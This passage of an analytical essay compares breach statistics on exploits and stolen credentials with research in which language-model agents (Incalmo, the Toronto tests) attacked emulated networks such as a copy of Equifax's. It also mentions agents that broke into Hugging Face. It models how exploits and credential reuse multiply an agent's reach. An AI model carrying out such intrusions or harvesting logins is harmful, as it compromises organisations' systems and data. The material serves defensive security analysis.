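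Exploits also ranked first in Mandiant's figures for 2025, for the sixth year running. Stolen credentials fell from 16% to 9% of the investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the attackers got in. But the ranking is very different for attacks on cloud services.

| How the attackers first got in | All investigations | Ransomware | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 32% | 27% | 6% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% | 10% | 16% |
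| Voice phishing | 11% | not listed | 23% |
| Email phishing | 6% | not listed | 15% |
| Through another organisation | 5% | not listed | 17% |
| Repeated password guessing | not listed | 20% | not listed |
| Access that another attacker already had | 10% | 30% | not listed |

The "stolen credentials" row leaves out many logins that attackers obtained by other means. Voice phishers often persuade somebody on the phone to reveal or reset a password. Attackers who get in through another organisation may use stolen tokens. If every case of phishing and every intrusion through another organisation involved a credential, credentials would account for 31% of all investigations, about the same as exploits, and 71% in the cloud. The true shares are lower, since some phishing emails deliver malware instead.

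The trend also varies by region. In Asia and the Pacific, exploits fell from 64% to 33% of Mandiant's investigations in one year, and stolen credentials accounted for 23%. A few large campaigns can probably change these percentages substantially, which makes the percentages a poor basis for predicting what agents will do.

More importantly, these figures describe only how attackers got in. Mandiant's list of common techniques is a better guide to what happened afterwards. Attackers used remote services, such as Remote Desktop and shared folders, in 30.6% of cases, and exploited an Internet-facing application in 27.7%. Using a remote service normally requires a valid login, so the numbers are consistent with attackers often breaking in with an exploit and then spreading with credentials. SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that some experts warned against treating credential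 abuse as a secondary concern.

### Exploits that arrive before the patch

Patching can reduce the number of vulnerable machines before an attack only if the patch is released before the attack begins. Google Cloud estimates from Mandiant's work that the average time between a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw has dropped to minus seven days, meaning exploitation came a week before the patch on average.

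An average like this can hide a lot of variation. If attackers exploited nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth 97 days before it, the average would also be minus seven days, but patching quickly would still have helped with nine of the ten. In one of Mandiant's examples, at least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's business software before the patch came out in April 2025. Six more exploited it afterwards, when the patch could have protected their victims.

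It isn't clear how much of this speed comes from AI. Verizon says AI has cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from months to hours in some cases, SecurityInfoWatch reports. But according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploits more to organisations falling behind on patching. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) also reports that organisations are fixing flaws more slowly. Mandiant doesn't regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches. Verizon's data end in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, so neither study covers the much stronger models of 2026.

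If models shorten the time further, attackers will have more working exploits at any given moment and will get into more machines where they can look for credentials.

### How exploits and credentials multiply each other

In the copy of Equifax's network, Incalmo entered two machines with an exploit and 48 with stolen logins, so credentials account for 96% of its moves. Asking which method did more can be misleading, though, because the attack needed both. Incalmo would have reached none of the 50 machines without the exploit, and with the exploit alone it would have reached two web servers and no databases.

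If an exploit opens e machines, and the credentials on each lead to c others on average, the total is roughly:

total = e × (1 + c)

This ignores any overlap between the machines that different credentials open. In the Equifax case, e is 2 and c is 24, because one server led to 48 databases and the other to none. The total is 2 × 25, or 50. If the exploit had opened four similar servers in a larger network, the total would have been 100. Finding logins to twice as many databases instead would have brought it to 98. Each method is worth more when the other improves, so economists would call them complements.

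This also happens in attacks without AI. Mandiant describes a Chinese espionage group that put a backdoor on network equipment that couldn't run security software. The group probably captured valid logins there and used them to enter the systems that ran the victims' virtual machines. It then copied whole virtual machines, including domain controllers and stores of secrets, and took credentials from the copies. An attacker who gets into one neglected device could therefore obtain nearly every login in an organisation.

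Exploits and credentials can also replace each other. If Incalmo could have exploited the databases directly, it wouldn't have needed the logins. A human attacker with a valuable zero-day has good reason to log in wherever possible, because every use of the exploit gives defenders a chance to discover the flaw and patch it. An agent that can find another zero-day for a few hundred dollars has less reason to save the one it has. Cheaper exploits would let agents find more credentials but also make some of them unnecessary.

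### More often, a larger share, or further with each login

Agents will probably use credentials more often in total than scripted worms did. They make more attacks practical, they can repeat attacks with little effort, and better exploits let them search more machines for credentials. But a single agent attack may not use more logins than a scripted worm did. NotPetya infected more than 40,000 machines at Merck, and if it logged in to even a quarter of them, it made over 10,000 successful logins at one company.

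Whether agents will use credentials for a larger share of their moves than scripted worms did depends on the worm they are compared with. WannaCry used no credentials, so almost any agent would use them for a larger share. NotPetya, by Microsoft's account, already spread mostly by logging in, which leaves less room for an increase. In the Toronto tests, only about one takeover in six required a stolen login, although the researchers' choice of weaknesses largely determined that. Models are quickly improving at exploits, so an agent in a network like the ones NotPetya hit would probably use credentials for a smaller share of its moves than NotPetya did.

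The share could still rise in cloud services, where few intrusions now begin with an exploit and one credential may work from anywhere on the Internet. It could also rise in companies that patch quickly but are careless with passwords.

Agents will plausibly get further with each credential than scripts do, mainly because they can use a login on a service that nobody prepared them for. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did this with several kinds of keys and tokens. But a script can also get into thousands of machines with one powerful login. An agent's advantage should be greatest with the many minor credentials that a script would overlook or be unable to use.

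Singer and colleagues nearly tested this by running Caldera and the language models in the same networks, but they compared whole attacks without isolating the use of credentials. A more direct test would give a script and an agent the same stolen credentials, block all exploits, and count the machines and accounts each one opened. The network would need to include cloud services and outside suppliers, because a script is likely to do almost as well as an agent if every login is for an ordinary Windows machine.
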